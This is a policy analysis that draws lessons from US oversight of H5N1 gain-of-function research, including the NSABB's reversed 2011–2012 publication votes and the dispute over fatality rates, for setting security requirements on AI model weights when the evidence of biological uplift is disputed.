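# Acting on disputed risk evidence: what the oversight of dangerous pathogen research teaches about protecting AI model weights

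## Background: dual-use research, model weights and disputed risk evidence

Governments sometimes have to decide whether to restrict a technology before experts agree on how dangerous it is. The United States has faced this decision since 2011 over experiments that make dangerous viruses more transmissible. Supporters expect this work to help the world prepare for pandemics, while critics fear that an accident, or someone repeating the experiments to cause harm, could start one. Artificial intelligence now raises a similar decision. Some AI models may help a person make a biological weapon, but studies disagree on how much, and someone has to decide how well developers must protect those models from theft.

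In both cases, a government that restricts too little cannot undo the mistake, because it cannot recall a published method, an escaped virus or a stolen file. Scientific American's *Biosecurity Panel Flailed in Oversight of Mutant Bird Flu* quotes Michael Osterholm, a public-health researcher who supported the virus work but worried about publishing it in full, on this point: "You can't unring a bell." If the government restricts too much, it can lift the restriction later, though it does not get the lost time back.

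### Dual-use and gain-of-function research

Dual-use research is work with a legitimate scientific purpose that someone could also misuse to threaten public health or national security. This roughly follows the official 2004 definition, which Shea (2007) quotes in *Oversight of Dual-Use Biological Research*, a report for the US Congress. The definition is broad because knowing how a germ causes disease helps people design both vaccines and weapons.

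US policy therefore works with a narrower class, dual-use research of concern (DURC). The government's March 2012 policy, reprinted in the National Academies' *Perspectives on Research with H5N1 Avian Influenza* (2013), defines DURC as research whose results one can reasonably anticipate could be directly misapplied to pose a significant threat with broad consequences. "Reasonably", "directly" and "significant" all require judgement. To give reviewers firmer criteria, the policy limited review to projects that involved both one of 15 listed agents and toxins and one of seven listed kinds of experimental effect.

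The lists were a compromise. In *Oversight of U.S. Taxpayer Funded High-Risk Virus Research*, Wolinetz (2024) told a Senate committee that, after years of discussion, experts still could not agree on a definition that covered dangerous studies without also covering too many low-risk ones. She had helped run the system while directing science policy at the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main US funder of medical research. She also conceded that the policy had a weak point, since a laboratory working with anything outside the 15 listed agents could ignore it altogether.

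The term "gain-of-function research" has caused even more trouble. In biology it means any research that gives an organism a new or stronger property, and the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security (2025) points out that much of this is not high-risk. The policy dispute concerns the small part that makes a pathogen more transmissible or more harmful. In 2014, the U.S. Government (2014) stopped new funding only for projects likely to make influenza viruses, or the SARS or MERS coronaviruses, more harmful or more transmissible in mammals through the air.

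Virologists disliked the term "gain-of-function" from the start, and the 2017 rules replaced it with "enhanced potential pandemic pathogen" (ePPP). NIH's *Notice Announcing the Removal of the Funding Pause for Gain-of-Function Research Projects* (2017) defines an ePPP as a pathogen whose transmissibility or virulence has been increased and which is likely to spread uncontrollably and cause serious illness or death in humans. The White House's *Improving the Safety and Security of Biological Research* (2025), a presidential order issued that May, revived the older term as "dangerous gain-of-function research", and the federal funding ban of July 2026 kept it. The wording matters because each restriction covers only the research that fits its definition.

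### The board that advises and cannot bind

In October 2001, letters carrying anthrax spores reached several public figures in the United States. The government responded by spending billions of dollars on defence against biological attack. Much of the money went to pathogen research, which increased the amount of work that could be misused. Congress asked the National Academies, which advise the government on science, how to oversee this research. In 2004, a panel led by the geneticist Gerald Fink published the Fink report, which named seven types of experiment that deserved close scrutiny and called for a national advisory board.

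That board is the National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity (NSABB). The Department of Health and Human Services chartered it in March 2004, but most accounts date its founding to 2005, when its members first met on 30 June. Scientists at the time were anxious to show that they could police their own work, and the board's design suited them. Miller reported at the launch, in *New US board for biosecurity*, that the approach relied on voluntary guidelines, with no penalties for those who ignored them.

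The board's powers remain modest. It advises on request, and the government may decline to follow its advice. The health secretary appoints up to 25 voting members from fields such as microbiology, law and national security, and federal agencies send nonvoting members. According to the April 2024 charter on NIH's *National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity (NSABB)* page, an NIH employee approves the agenda of every meeting, and the board's estimated staff support is one fifth of one post. NIH also funds much of the research the board advises on.

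The board's first real case came in 2005, when two teams wanted to publish their reconstructions of the 1918 influenza virus and its genetic sequence. The board agreed unanimously that the scientific benefit outweighed the risk of misuse. Paul Keim, its acting chair in 2012, later told *Nature* that he had some regrets and wished the members had had more time to deliberate. The board did not face another case as hard until 2011, when it received two papers on H5N1 bird flu.

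Most of the rules that developed around the board are tied to federal funding. The Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Oversight of Laboratory Biosafety and Biosecurity* (2023) distinguishes the few legal requirements, chiefly the licensing of laboratories that hold listed dangerous agents, from guidance that is mandatory only for federally funded research. A private company that takes no federal money may not have to follow any of that guidance.

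### Model weights, theft and uplift

An AI model's weights are the numbers that training adjusts until the model performs well. Anyone who copies the weights has the model. Because weights are stored as computer files, an intruder or a dishonest employee can copy them without removing the original, and the developer may not notice.

A developer that runs a model on its own machines can refuse requests, watch for misuse and cut off customers, but it has no such control over a stolen copy. A thief with suitable hardware can run the copy out of the developer's sight and retrain it to stop refusing requests. Weight security is the set of measures that prevent such theft, from access controls to staff screening. It serves no purpose for an open-weight model, whose developer lets anyone download the weights.

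How much protection a model needs depends partly on its uplift, meaning how much more a person can do with the model than with other available tools, such as the internet. A model that only explains what any textbook explains may look alarming but provide no uplift. Developers and lawmakers try to turn uplift into rules by setting a capability threshold, a level of model ability at which stronger safeguards become compulsory. Such a threshold works well when everyone can see whether a model has crossed it, but the evidence on biological weapons does not yet allow that.

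Pathogen oversight and AI already overlap a little. The NSABB's latest listed assignment is to find ways of reducing the risks of computational models in biology, including tests of whether AI models can assist with particular dual-use tasks. The *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026) excludes purely computational research from its ban unless a foreign entity of concern takes part. It also directs the White House science office to have a group monitor the field. Neither the assignment nor the policy sets a rule for protecting model weights.

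### Two errors, two standards

A government facing a disputed danger can err by restricting something harmless or by permitting something dangerous, and both errors hurt people. Wolinetz stressed the harm caused when research isn't done, such as a vaccine that arrives late because nobody studied the virus in time. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Oversight of Gain-of-Function Research with Pathogens*, experts on each side appeal to the public's well-being.

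A little arithmetic shows when the disagreement matters. Let *p* be the probability that the danger is real, *H* the harm if it is real and the government permits the activity, and *C* the cost of restricting something harmless. Suppose also that a restriction fully prevents the harm, and leave out its cost in the cases where the danger was real. Restricting then has the lower expected cost when

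*p* × *H* > (1 − *p*) × *C*.

If *H* is a thousand times *C*, the restriction is worthwhile when *p* exceeds about 0.1 per cent. Two experts who put the probability at 1 and 10 per cent should therefore choose the same policy, despite their tenfold disagreement. If their estimates were 0.01 and 1 per cent, they should choose different policies, because the threshold lies between them. Much of the dispute, though, is about *H* and *C*. Someone who believes that virus experiments are vital to stopping natural pandemics thinks *C* is enormous, which makes their threshold far higher.

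Since nobody can estimate these numbers with confidence, rules usually rely on a standard of evidence instead. A rule-in standard requires protection once evidence shows that the danger is present, while a rule-out standard requires it unless evidence shows that the danger is absent.

Suppose the parent of a child with a severe nut allergy is handed an unlabelled biscuit. Under a rule-in standard, the parent withholds the biscuit only if there is some sign of nuts, so the child eats it. Under a rule-out standard, the parent withholds it until something shows that it contains no nuts, so the child goes without. The parent has no evidence in either case, yet the two standards lead to opposite outcomes. A sensible parent might put the biscuit aside and phone the bakery. This is an interim measure, a temporary restriction that holds while someone gathers evidence, and its value depends on the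 evidence being sought.

A rule-in standard treats an unstudied danger like one that careful study has dismissed, so the people it would restrict have little reason to investigate. A rule-out standard can be impossible to meet, because no experiment can show that a risk is zero, so it needs a stated threshold below which a risk counts as none.

Pathogen policy contains something close to each. In March 2012 the NSABB leaned towards rule-in, favouring unrestricted publication unless the information posed a significant, near-term risk through direct misuse, or a risk too grave for any benefit to justify. The 2026 policy leans the other way for borderline work. Research that could potentially produce a listed dangerous outcome, with serious consequences for society, may receive federal money only after an independent body has reviewed it to ensure that it falls outside the ban. The policy does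 not require certainty, however, because it defines "the potential" for an outcome as a likelihood that relevant experts consider non-trivial, and excludes outcomes that are technically possible but highly unlikely.

### Timeline, 2011 to July 2026

The United States moved from advice to a pause, then to case-by-case review under the P3CO framework (the 2017 rules for funding proposals involving an enhanced potential pandemic pathogen, or ePPP), and finally to a ban. During the last step, a merged policy was one day from taking effect when the president ordered its revision or replacement within 120 days, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Recent Executive Actions Related to Gain-of-Function Research and Laboratory Biosafety*. The new policy came more than ten months after the early September 2025 deadline. Reason (2025) reported that NIH suspended funding for 40 experiments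 in the meantime.

| Date | Event | Source |
|---|---|---|
| 12 October 2011 | NSABB members begin to receive two unpublished H5N1 papers | Scientific American |
| 21 November 2011 | NSABB recommends redaction: publish the conclusions, keep methods and data for approved readers | Scientific American |
| 20 January 2012 | Flu researchers announce a voluntary 60-day pause | National Academies |
| 29 March 2012 | Government issues its first DURC policy | National Academies |
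| 30 March 2012 | NSABB reverses itself and recommends publishing both papers | National Academies |
| 2 May and 22 June 2012 | The two papers appear | National Academies |
| 2013 | Health department begins special review of certain H5N1 proposals | Wolinetz |
| 17 October 2014 | Government pauses new funding for certain gain-of-function research | U.S. Government |
| May 2016 | NSABB delivers its recommendations on gain-of-function research | Wolinetz |
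| 19 December 2017 | Funding pause ends; P3CO framework begins | NIH |
| March 2023 | NSABB publishes proposals for a new oversight framework | NIH |
| May 2024 | White House merges the DURC and ePPP rules into one policy | Wolinetz |
| 5 May 2025 | President orders the merged policy revised or replaced | Congressional Research Service |
| July 2025 | NIH suspends funding for 40 experiments | Reason |
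| 20 July 2026 | Government bans federal funding for "dangerous gain-of-function" research | U.S. Government |

### Four questions for every mechanism

Four questions make it easier to compare an advisory vote, a funding pause and a ban, and they apply equally to a rule about model weights.

In November 2011 the NSABB worked from two manuscripts and the analysis it could assemble in a few weeks. By the following March it had also received revised manuscripts, unpublished field data and a classified briefing. When a body changes its position, a record of what it knew at each point helps to show whether it learned something or gave way to pressure.

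Two panels with identical evidence will reach different conclusions if one looks for signs of danger and the other for signs of safety. Outsiders will think the panels disagree about the science, when they applied different standards.

NIH ran the board that judged the H5N1 papers, and it had a stake in the decision because it had paid for the experiments. An AI company that tests its own model for uplift has a comparable stake, because it must buy expensive security if the result is positive.

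Whether a decision can be reversed has to be judged separately for the rule and for its consequences, since a government can withdraw permission to publish but cannot undo what has already been published. Restrictions are easier to reverse, though the process can be slow. Officials expected the 2014 funding pause to last less than a year, but it lasted more than three.

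## What scientists disputed about the H5N1 experiments

H5N1 is a bird flu virus that has devastated poultry flocks across Asia. It rarely infects people and hardly ever passes from person to person, but most of those known to have caught it have died. Until 2011, scientists did not know whether it could ever spread easily among mammals. That year two teams reported altered viruses that spread through the air between ferrets, which flu researchers commonly use as stand-ins for people. Ron Fouchier of Erasmus Medical Center in Rotterdam led one team, and Yoshihiro Kawaoka of the University of Wisconsin-Madison and the University of Tokyo led the other.

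The US National Institute of Allergy and Infectious Diseases, part of NIH, funded both experiments (Cohen, 2012, *Surprising Twist in Debate Over Lab-Made H5N1*). In a statement that the National Academies reprint, NIH said it funded the research because H5N1 might evolve in nature into a form that spreads among people, and because learning what makes the virus transmissible would help governments prepare.

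Officials reviewed Fouchier's project before it began, according to an article he and two colleagues wrote for *Science*, excerpted in the Center for Vaccine Ethics and Policy's *Policy Forum* (2012). Outside reviewers favoured the funding proposal, and the Dutch government issued a permit in 2007 after its scientific advisers judged the risk to people and the environment negligible under the proposed conditions. The NSABB later described the potential for public harm as "of unusually high magnitude". These judgements do not strictly conflict, since the Dutch advisers assessed work inside one laboratory, while the board was mainly worried about what others could do with the published methods.

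### What the viruses did to ferrets

In September 2011 Fouchier told a conference in Malta that his virus spread as efficiently as seasonal flu. Two months later he called it "probably one of the most dangerous viruses you can make". Press reports said the virus killed ferrets, and ABC News reported that airborne spread killed all 40 exposed animals.

Cohen reported that Fouchier gave a much milder account at a public meeting in Washington on 29 February 2012. Fouchier said the virus had spread to three of four ferrets in a neighbouring cage, but it multiplied more slowly than seasonal flu and reached lower levels. None of the ferrets that caught it through the air became severely ill. In a second set of experiments, the team infected eight ferrets directly; one became severely ill and none died. The virus killed only animals that received very high doses.

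Kawaoka had already said that his virus killed no ferrets. According to CIDRAP News' *Virus in one controversial H5N1 study wasn't lethal* (2012), he wrote in January that the virus was no more harmful to ferrets than the 2009 pandemic strain, and that current vaccines and antiviral drugs worked against it.

The experiments used very few animals, and a virus that killed three ferrets in ten would still kill none of the eight about one time in 17. Much of the argument was about how lethal and how transmissible the viruses were, but experts whom the World Health Organization (WHO) convened in February 2012 noted that neither team had designed its study to measure either.

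Cohen contacted seven of the NSABB's 23 members after the Washington meeting, and all said the milder account did not, on first impression, change their views. One of them, the microbiologist Arturo Casadevall, pointed out that the virus could exchange genes with other flu viruses and that "we have no idea what will come out". A month later, most of the board concluded that the altered viruses did not appear to be both highly lethal and transmissible through the air.

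### From ferrets to people

Virologists generally regard ferrets as the best animal model for influenza, according to *Dangerous for ferrets* (2012). But Peter Palese and Taia Wang, flu researchers at Mount Sinai School of Medicine, warned against relying on them too heavily. In an article quoted in Virology Blog's *h5n1 facts not fear* (2012), they argued that ferrets catch flu easily and are more likely than people to develop disease throughout the body. A virus that spreads among ferrets might not spread among people.

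Fouchier was also optimistic because, in an earlier experiment, ferrets that had already had seasonal flu did not become severely ill from natural H5N1, and nearly everyone has had seasonal flu. Michael Osterholm, who sat on the NSABB, replied that no data beyond this animal model supported the claim. The objection is fair, because doubts about using ferrets to predict human illness apply to reassuring results as well as alarming ones. Such doubts widen the range of possible outcomes for people without making the mild ones more likely.

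### Repeating the work

The board feared that the full papers would help someone make a similar virus. Kawaoka answered that enough information to do so was already public, so withholding the details would hinder legitimate scientists without removing the risk. The WHO group largely agreed with him, noting that both teams had used familiar methods and that a knowledgeable scientist could work out what an edited paper had left out.

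Palese and Wang defended publication for a different reason: they argued that nobody could realistically use the two papers to produce a weapon. This does not fit easily with Kawaoka's answer. If many laboratories could already repeat the work, publication would add little danger, but only because the danger was already widespread. If hardly anyone could, the details would matter most to the few groups that had the skill but lacked the knowledge.

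### Early warning and vaccines

Some of the genetic changes that the two teams identified had already turned up in wild viruses. Kawaoka argued that health officials who knew which changes to look for could spot a dangerous strain early and choose vaccines to match.

More than a dozen flu experts told *Nature* that they valued the research but doubted it would bring significant benefits soon, CIDRAP News reported. In the previous year, laboratories worldwide had submitted partial genetic sequences from only 160 H5N1 samples to the main public database, and they often sequenced samples months or years after collecting them. Asked whether monitors could catch a change in time to stop a pandemic, Ilaria Capua, an Italian specialist in animal flu, said, "Not with the surveillance we have now." These sceptics were thinking of existing monitoring. The WHO group was considering what the findings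 might make possible, and it was more hopeful and preferred full publication.

Timing was also a problem for vaccines. Osterholm and Kelley, in *Mammalian-Transmissible H5N1 Influenza*, pointed out that vaccine had arrived too late in each of the previous three pandemics. In 2009 the US supply became ample only after the second wave had subsided, and the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) estimated that the vaccine prevented just 200 to 520 US deaths. Kawaoka's assurance that vaccines worked against his virus would matter little if most people caught it before they could be vaccinated.

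### Counting cases and deaths

Scientists argued longest about how deadly the natural virus was. By February 2012 the WHO had confirmed 584 human cases of H5N1, 345 of them fatal, a fatality rate of 59 per cent. The 1918 flu, the deadliest pandemic of the twentieth century, killed about 2 per cent of those it infected. Palese and Wang wrote that the H5N1 figure was probably "orders of magnitude too high", meaning at least a hundred times too high.

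Their argument began with the WHO's definition of a confirmed case, which required an acute respiratory illness with fever, known exposure to the virus in the previous seven days and a positive test from an approved laboratory. In practice, a person had to reach a hospital that could take a sample and send it for testing. A villager who felt unwell for two days and recovered at home would not be counted, so the figures over-represented severe cases, which are the most likely to be fatal.

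The official count also missed deaths. Timothy Uyeki, a CDC epidemiologist, described one in Scientific American's *Dread Reckoning* (2012). An 11-year-old girl fell ill in 2004, and her hospital thought she had dengue fever. Her aunt and mother then caught H5N1, and the mother died. By the time doctors recognised the disease, the girl had died and been cremated, so she could not be tested. The official record therefore includes only two of the family's three cases.

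### What the antibody surveys showed

Researchers look for missed H5N1 infections by testing people who have been near sick birds or patients for antibodies, which suggest a past infection. On 23 February 2012, Wang, Palese and the biostatistician Michael Parides published a pooled analysis of 20 such surveys, covering 12,677 people. According to CIDRAP News' *Debate on H5N1 death rate and missed cases continues* (2012), they found antibodies in 1.2 per cent of people in the surveys that used WHO criteria and 1.9 per cent in the others. They accepted that these data could not yield an accurate fatality rate, but argued that an infection rate of 1 to 2 per cent would probably mean millions of infections.

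The next day Osterholm and Kelley published a figure of 0.47 per cent, or 26 of 5,487 people. They concluded that surveillance had missed few mild infections and that the evidence supported the official fatality rates, which ranged from 30 to 80 per cent across countries.

The two groups had counted different surveys. Wang and colleagues included work on the 1997 outbreak in Hong Kong, where a different strain circulated and unusually many people had antibodies. Osterholm and Kelley left it out. Wang and colleagues put the share of poultry workers with antibodies at 3.2 per cent in the surveys around that outbreak and 0.5 per cent in the rest. When both groups used WHO criteria and excluded Hong Kong, their results agreed almost exactly. Osterholm and Kelley had the stronger argument for excluding it, because the WHO's 584 cases omit the 1997 outbreak, and counting its mild infections but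 not its deaths would make the virus look safer than it was.

The definition of a positive blood test also mattered. WHO criteria require antibodies that a laboratory can still detect after diluting the sample 80-fold. A survey of 800 Thai villagers, which Palese and Wang had cited in January, accepted a tenfold dilution and found antibodies to one H5N1 strain in 5.6 per cent. Its senior author, Gregory Gray, told Scientific American that his team chose the lower threshold because antibodies fade with time. But a lower threshold also picks up antibodies to ordinary human flu, and Gray called it "a stretch" to treat every positive as an H5N1 infection.

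Even an agreed figure of about 0.5 per cent is not enough to calculate a fatality rate, because nobody knew how many people had been exposed. If 2.5 million people had as much contact with the virus as those in the surveys, Osterholm and Kelley's 0.47 per cent would mean about 11,700 infections, 20 times the official count. Their data therefore support the official rate only if such close contact was rare or many of the positives were false. Many could have been false, because a test that wrongly flagged one in 200 uninfected people would produce about 27 positives among 5,487 of them, one more than the surveys found.

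In June 2012, Maria Van Kerkhove of Imperial College London and colleagues replied that a low rate of positive tests is weak evidence of infection, because false positives also occur at low rates among people with no known exposure (CIDRAP News, *Debate over H5N1 fatality rate flares again*, 2012). Wang and Palese answered that the tests miss real infections, since only about 70 per cent of patients with confirmed H5N1 test positive for antibodies. Correcting for this would raise the rate only from 0.47 per cent to about 0.67 per cent. Their estimate of millions of infections depended far more on the rural population of four affected countries, about one billion people. One per cent of that population is ten million people, but the surveys had mostly sampled people close to an outbreak, and there was little reason to assume that a billion villagers had similar contact.

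Later reviews supported Osterholm and Kelley's view that mild infections were uncommon, though they did not establish the true fatality rate. Osterholm's centre publishes CIDRAP News, so the independent reviews carry particular weight here. Chen, Wang and colleagues (2020), in *Serological evidence of human infections with highly pathogenic avian influenza A(H5N1) virus*, examined 66 surveys and concluded that mild infections were uncommon. They found antibodies in 3.3 per cent of exposed people in the 1997 Hong Kong studies and in 0.1 per cent in later studies.

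### What a lower fatality rate would change

Osterholm had another argument, which did not depend on winning the dispute about surveys. He and Kelley wrote that H5N1 could become 10 to 20 times less lethal and still cause a more severe pandemic than that of 1918. The arithmetic is the same if the virus is unchanged but has infected more people than the official count shows. Let *k* be the number of true infections for each confirmed case, and hold deaths at 345:

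fatality rate = 345 ÷ (584 × *k*).

With *k* at 20, there are 11,680 infections and the rate is 2.95 per cent. The table extends the calculation. Its figure for the 2009 pandemic, about one death per 10,000 infections, comes from the Harvard epidemiologist Marc Lipsitch.

| Infections per confirmed case | Total infections | Fatality rate | Comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 584 | 59% | About 30 times the 1918 rate |
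| 20 | 11,680 | 3% | Above the 1918 rate |
| 30 | 17,520 | 2% | About the 1918 rate |
| 60 | 35,040 | 1% | About 100 times the 2009 rate |
| 5,900 | 3.4 million | 0.01% | About the 2009 rate |

The argument has a gap, because surveillance might miss infections and the virus might also weaken as it adapted to people. If each of these lowered the estimated fatality rate tenfold, it would fall to 0.6 per cent, well below that of the 1918 pandemic. A virus with that rate would still kill about six million people if it infected a billion.

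The dispute over H5N1's fatality rate made little difference to whether a transmissible strain would be a catastrophe, because almost every plausible rate implied that it would be. Uyeki thought surveillance had possibly missed hundreds of infections but probably not tens of thousands, which would keep the rate above that of the 1918 pandemic. The rate could fall to that of the 2009 pandemic only if surveillance had missed millions of infections, as some claimed, and if almost no deaths had gone uncounted.

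Robert Krug, a flu researcher at the University of Texas, believed that H5N1's true fatality rate was below 60 per cent but still too high for the world to tolerate in a virus that spread between people. He also wanted both papers published in full. These views are consistent because the expected harm from publication depends on more than the fatality rate. It is the product of the chance that the papers lead someone to release such a virus, the chance that it spreads among people, the number it infects and the share it kills. Cutting the fatality rate from 59 to 3 per cent reduces that product about 20-fold. If two experts put the added chance of a release at one in 100 and one in 10,000, their estimates of the harm differ 100-fold even if they agree on the other quantities, and they still have to weigh the benefits of publication.

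The publication decision could therefore stay the same despite a large error about the fatality rate, but still depend on how far the altered viruses would spread or how much the papers would help someone copy them. Lipsitch advised governments to "plan for the possibility that the optimists are wrong" when experts disagree. This advice is useful for the fatality rate, where it is clear who the optimists are. It is harder to apply to publication, because one side was optimistic that nobody would misuse the papers and the other was optimistic that health officials could manage without them.

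## How the US advisory board reached two opposite recommendations

The NSABB had to decide about publication while scientists were still arguing over the viruses. The papers reached it late, after both teams had finished their experiments and sent manuscripts to journals, Fouchier to *Science* and Kawaoka to *Nature*. According to *H5N1* (Ehrlich, 2014), an account by a retired judge who sat on the board, the White House's national security staff saw the manuscripts and took their concerns to the health department, which asked the board for advice.

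Nobody had flagged the work when NIH funded it. In 2006 a panel of experts advised NIH to study how bird flu might start to spread between people. Scientific American quotes one panelist, the virologist Robert Webster, as saying dual-use concerns "didn't really surface". A year later the NSABB proposed that researchers check their projects for such concerns from the start, but scientists resisted the extra procedures and the government did not act. By October 2011 the viruses existed, and the board could advise only on what to publish.

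### The first recommendation

Eight members received the manuscripts first, with instructions to destroy them after the review. The rest of the 22 voting members soon joined the review, along with about two dozen nonvoting members and advisers. Over five and a half weeks they exchanged hundreds of emails and spent more than 24 hours on conference calls. Paul Keim, the acting chair, later told a hearing of the Senate Committee on Homeland Security and Governmental Affairs that the review took more effort than the timetable allowed (*Biological Security*, 2012).

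Arturo Casadevall disliked the idea of withholding information at first because he feared a slippery slope, but the data and the expert analysis persuaded him that the experiments were too easy to repeat. The board explained its collective reasoning in *Science* on 31 January 2012, in an article reprinted by the National Academies. It argued that governments could prepare for a natural pandemic once they knew that H5N1 could spread among mammals, and that they did not need the laboratory methods to do so. Publishing the finding without the methods would therefore provide the main benefit at the lowest risk. The members admitted that the risk was hard to assess because it depended on the intentions and abilities of unknown people.

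Accounts differ on how united the board was. Holtcamp (2012), in *One Study, Two Paths*, reported that all 23 members voted for redaction. Keim (2012), in *Testimony of Dr. Paul S. Keim*, told senators that the board unanimously opposed full publication but was split in its vote for redaction. The *Science* article fits Keim's version, because it describes the board as unanimous only about greatly limiting the details. Keim did not say what the outvoted members wanted, but since they also opposed full publication, they presumably wanted neither paper published at all.

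The board also lacked some of the evidence it needed. Kathleen Vogel of Cornell University, in *Better Threat Assessments Needed on Dual-Use Science* in International Security, found that members spoke to Fouchier and Kawaoka but did not visit their laboratories or interview at length the staff who did the experiments. They could not judge how much the work depended on tacit knowledge, the practical skill people learn at the bench and never write down. If it depended heavily on this skill, the papers would help an outsider less than Casadevall feared. Intelligence analysts, who might have assessed whether anyone hostile had the skill, became involved only after the board made its recommendation.

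### Why redaction failed

The health department announced and adopted the recommendation on 20 December 2011. It could only ask the authors and journals to comply, and they agreed. Holtcamp reported that *Science* agreed on the condition that the government provide a written plan for giving the missing details to responsible scientists who needed them. The government said it was working on one.

No suitable system existed for deciding who could receive the redacted details, sending them securely to people in many countries and preventing leaks. The WHO put this problem to 22 participants in Geneva on 16 and 17 February 2012, after letting them read both papers in full and in redacted form. They agreed that redaction was "not viable" for these two papers, because nobody could set up such a system quickly and public health officials needed the findings urgently. They accepted that other research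 might need such a system in future.

The Geneva meeting carries less weight as a judgement of the danger, because the WHO had asked participants to find practical solutions and leave the wider social concerns for a later meeting, and most of those present were academic flu researchers. But their practical objections were sound, and others confirmed them. Francis Collins, the director of NIH, told the board in March that export controls and foreign freedom-of-information laws ruled out a quick solution. Ken Berns, a geneticist on the board, told Holtcamp that no agency was willing to run the system.

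Redaction also threatened a 2011 agreement among the WHO's member states, reached after years of negotiation, on sharing flu samples and the benefits of studying them. Countries such as Indonesia, where H5N1 had ruined poultry farmers, had supplied the world with information about the virus. Their officials saw redaction as the United States withholding information about a disease that threatened their own people first.

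### The second recommendation

The board met in closed session at NIH on 29 and 30 March 2012. Members spent two hours reading the revised manuscripts. They then heard from both research teams, questioned Fouchier for about two hours and received unpublished field data and a classified briefing. All 18 voting members present recommended publishing Kawaoka's paper in full. They voted 12 to 6 in favour of publishing Fouchier's paper.

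Keim told senators that members saw Kawaoka's virus as less dangerous from the start, whereas Fouchier had altered natural H5N1 directly. The two sides gave their reasons in the NSABB's *Findings and Recommendations* (2012).

| Issue | Majority | Minority |
|---|---|---|
| Could someone misuse the Fouchier data soon? | No, the data were "not immediately enabling" | Yes, they were "immediately and directly enabling" |
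| How dangerous was Fouchier's virus? | It did not appear to be both highly harmful and transmissible through the air | It spread through the air and appeared to be as harmful as natural H5N1 |
| Would the data help health officials? | They might improve monitoring, risk assessment and vaccine choice, though this needed more research | Probably not soon, because monitoring was too slow and wild viruses might evolve differently |
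| How did international cooperation bear on the decision? | Withholding the data could damage it | It was essential, but the benefits of sharing these data were unlikely to come soon |
| What should happen to the paper? | Publish after clarifications | Do not publish the data, methods or conclusions |

The term "enabling" combined two issues, whether the paper would help someone copy the virus and whether the copy would be dangerous. In November the board had worried that others could copy the virus. When it considered the revised paper, the majority argued that the virus seemed less dangerous than members had feared. It did not argue that copying had become harder, and the paper still contained the methods.

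The evidence that the altered virus was milder was thin. It came from the few ferrets that had caught Fouchier's virus through the air without becoming severely ill. Ordinary H5N1 did not spread between ferrets this way, so there were no natural infections to compare these with. Thomas Inglesby, who directed a biosecurity centre at the University of Pittsburgh Medical Center, pointed out to the Senate Committee on Homeland Security and Governmental Affairs that both viruses killed ferrets when researchers put them directly into the animals' airways. This was the only test that allowed a comparison, and the altered virus did not look milder in it. David Relman, a Stanford microbiologist who voted against publication, also saw no data that convinced him it was less harmful than the natural virus it came from. Keim said that even the 12 members who voted for publication were uneasy.

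The board also described its standard differently. In January it justified redaction by finding that the potential for harm was significant and exceeded the benefits of full publication. In March it leaned towards a rule-in standard, which justified withholding information only if the risk was near-term or outweighed any possible benefit. If a paper would help a skilled group build a weapon in five years' time, the January wording might justify withholding its methods. Under the March wording, the delay would count in favour of publication, unless members thought the danger exceptionally grave.

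The majority somewhat qualified its conclusion with the condition that Fouchier leave out any additional information that would help someone build a virus that was both highly harmful and transmissible through the air. The board could not make redaction work for this paper, but it still wanted to keep certain information out of print.

### What changed between the votes

Collins and the health secretary accepted the new recommendations in April. In *Statement by NIH Director Francis Collins, M.D., Ph.D. on the NSABB Review*, Collins (2012) said that the board had considered clearer manuscripts, the views of flu experts, unpublished field data and security information. He did not mention that redaction had become unworkable.

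The revised manuscripts described the same experiments the board had reviewed in November, with a fuller explanation of the benefits and safety precautions. Fouchier also made clear that airborne infection had not killed his ferrets.

Based on new field data about how H5N1 was spreading and evolving in nature, the majority concluded that knowing the altered viruses' genetic changes could improve monitoring. Relman complained that he did not have enough time to assess some of the data, which no independent scientists had reviewed. Even if the majority was right about the data, they strengthened the case for the benefits without reducing the danger.

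The classified briefing was one of the main reasons for the board's reversal, and Keim said it had "a great effect". Analysts from the National Intelligence Council and the National Counterterrorism Center gave many members the impression that full publication would not appreciably increase the risk of misuse, while withholding the papers would probably harm international relations. The board had examined the ferret experiments for hours, but most members were academic scientists with no means of checking the analysts' assessment. The briefers spoke at the "secret" level and said that their supporting evidence was more highly classified, so the board "pretty much had to take this assessment on faith".

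Losing the option to redact could have changed votes without changing any member's view of the danger. Suppose a member scores the benefit of full publication at 10 and its expected harm at 8, for a net value of 2. Redaction would keep a benefit of 7 and cut the harm to 2, for a net value of 5. Publishing nothing has a value of 0. In November this member votes for redaction over full publication. In March, with the same scores but no option to redact, the member votes for full publication.

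At least some members seem to have reasoned this way. Keim and several colleagues said after the March meeting that they would have preferred to publish the papers with controlled access to some of the data. The majority also urged the government to build a system for sharing sensitive findings, and predicted that results too dangerous to publish widely would appear "in the very near future". Nobody can tell from the vote how many of the 12 had become less worried and how many could no longer have the option they preferred, so the reversal doesn't show that the danger had been exaggerated.

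### Osterholm's complaint and the NIH's reply

Michael Osterholm had voted to publish Kawaoka's paper but not Fouchier's. On 12 April he sent a six-page letter to Amy Patterson, NIH's associate director for science policy, and to his fellow members. Someone leaked it within a day. CIDRAP News' *NSABB member says officials stacked deck for board's H5N1 decision* (2012) quotes his main charge, that the agenda and the choice of speakers were "designed to produce the outcome that occurred". He thought officials wanted a way out of a difficult position more than a careful weighing of risks and benefits, but he said he was not alleging a sinister motive.

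Osterholm complained that the board had heard from no disinterested expert on whether people with modest skills could repeat the work. The specialists who addressed this did similar research themselves and had a stake in the board's decision. He also objected that nobody directly involved in H5N1 monitoring spoke. CTV News' *U.S. board urge limits on data in Dutch bird flu study* reported that members heard how valuable the data would be for monitoring but received no briefing on whether existing systems could detect a changing virus in time. He called the security briefing "useless", partly because it ignored the possibility that irresponsible researchers would repeat the experiments in unsafe laboratories.

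CIDRAP News' *NIH rejects charge it slanted the H5N1 agenda for NSABB* (2012) summarises Patterson's reply of 25 April. She wrote that NIH had sent members a draft agenda on 21 March and had no record of a comment from Osterholm. She argued that the board's experts were chosen for their impartiality and had discussed at length whether the papers would enable misuse. She added that officials from the US agriculture department and the WHO had represented the field of H5N1 monitoring. She said she could not discuss the security briefing, but many members had told her it was thorough and helpful.

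Osterholm said he had tried to have senior flu experts invited, while Patterson said NIH had received no suggestions from him. It is unclear from their letters who was right. Asked about Osterholm's claim that the witness list was biased, Keim largely agreed, telling senators, "I think that is true." The main speakers at the meeting were Fouchier, Kawaoka and a researcher who collaborated with both, and all three had an interest in publication.

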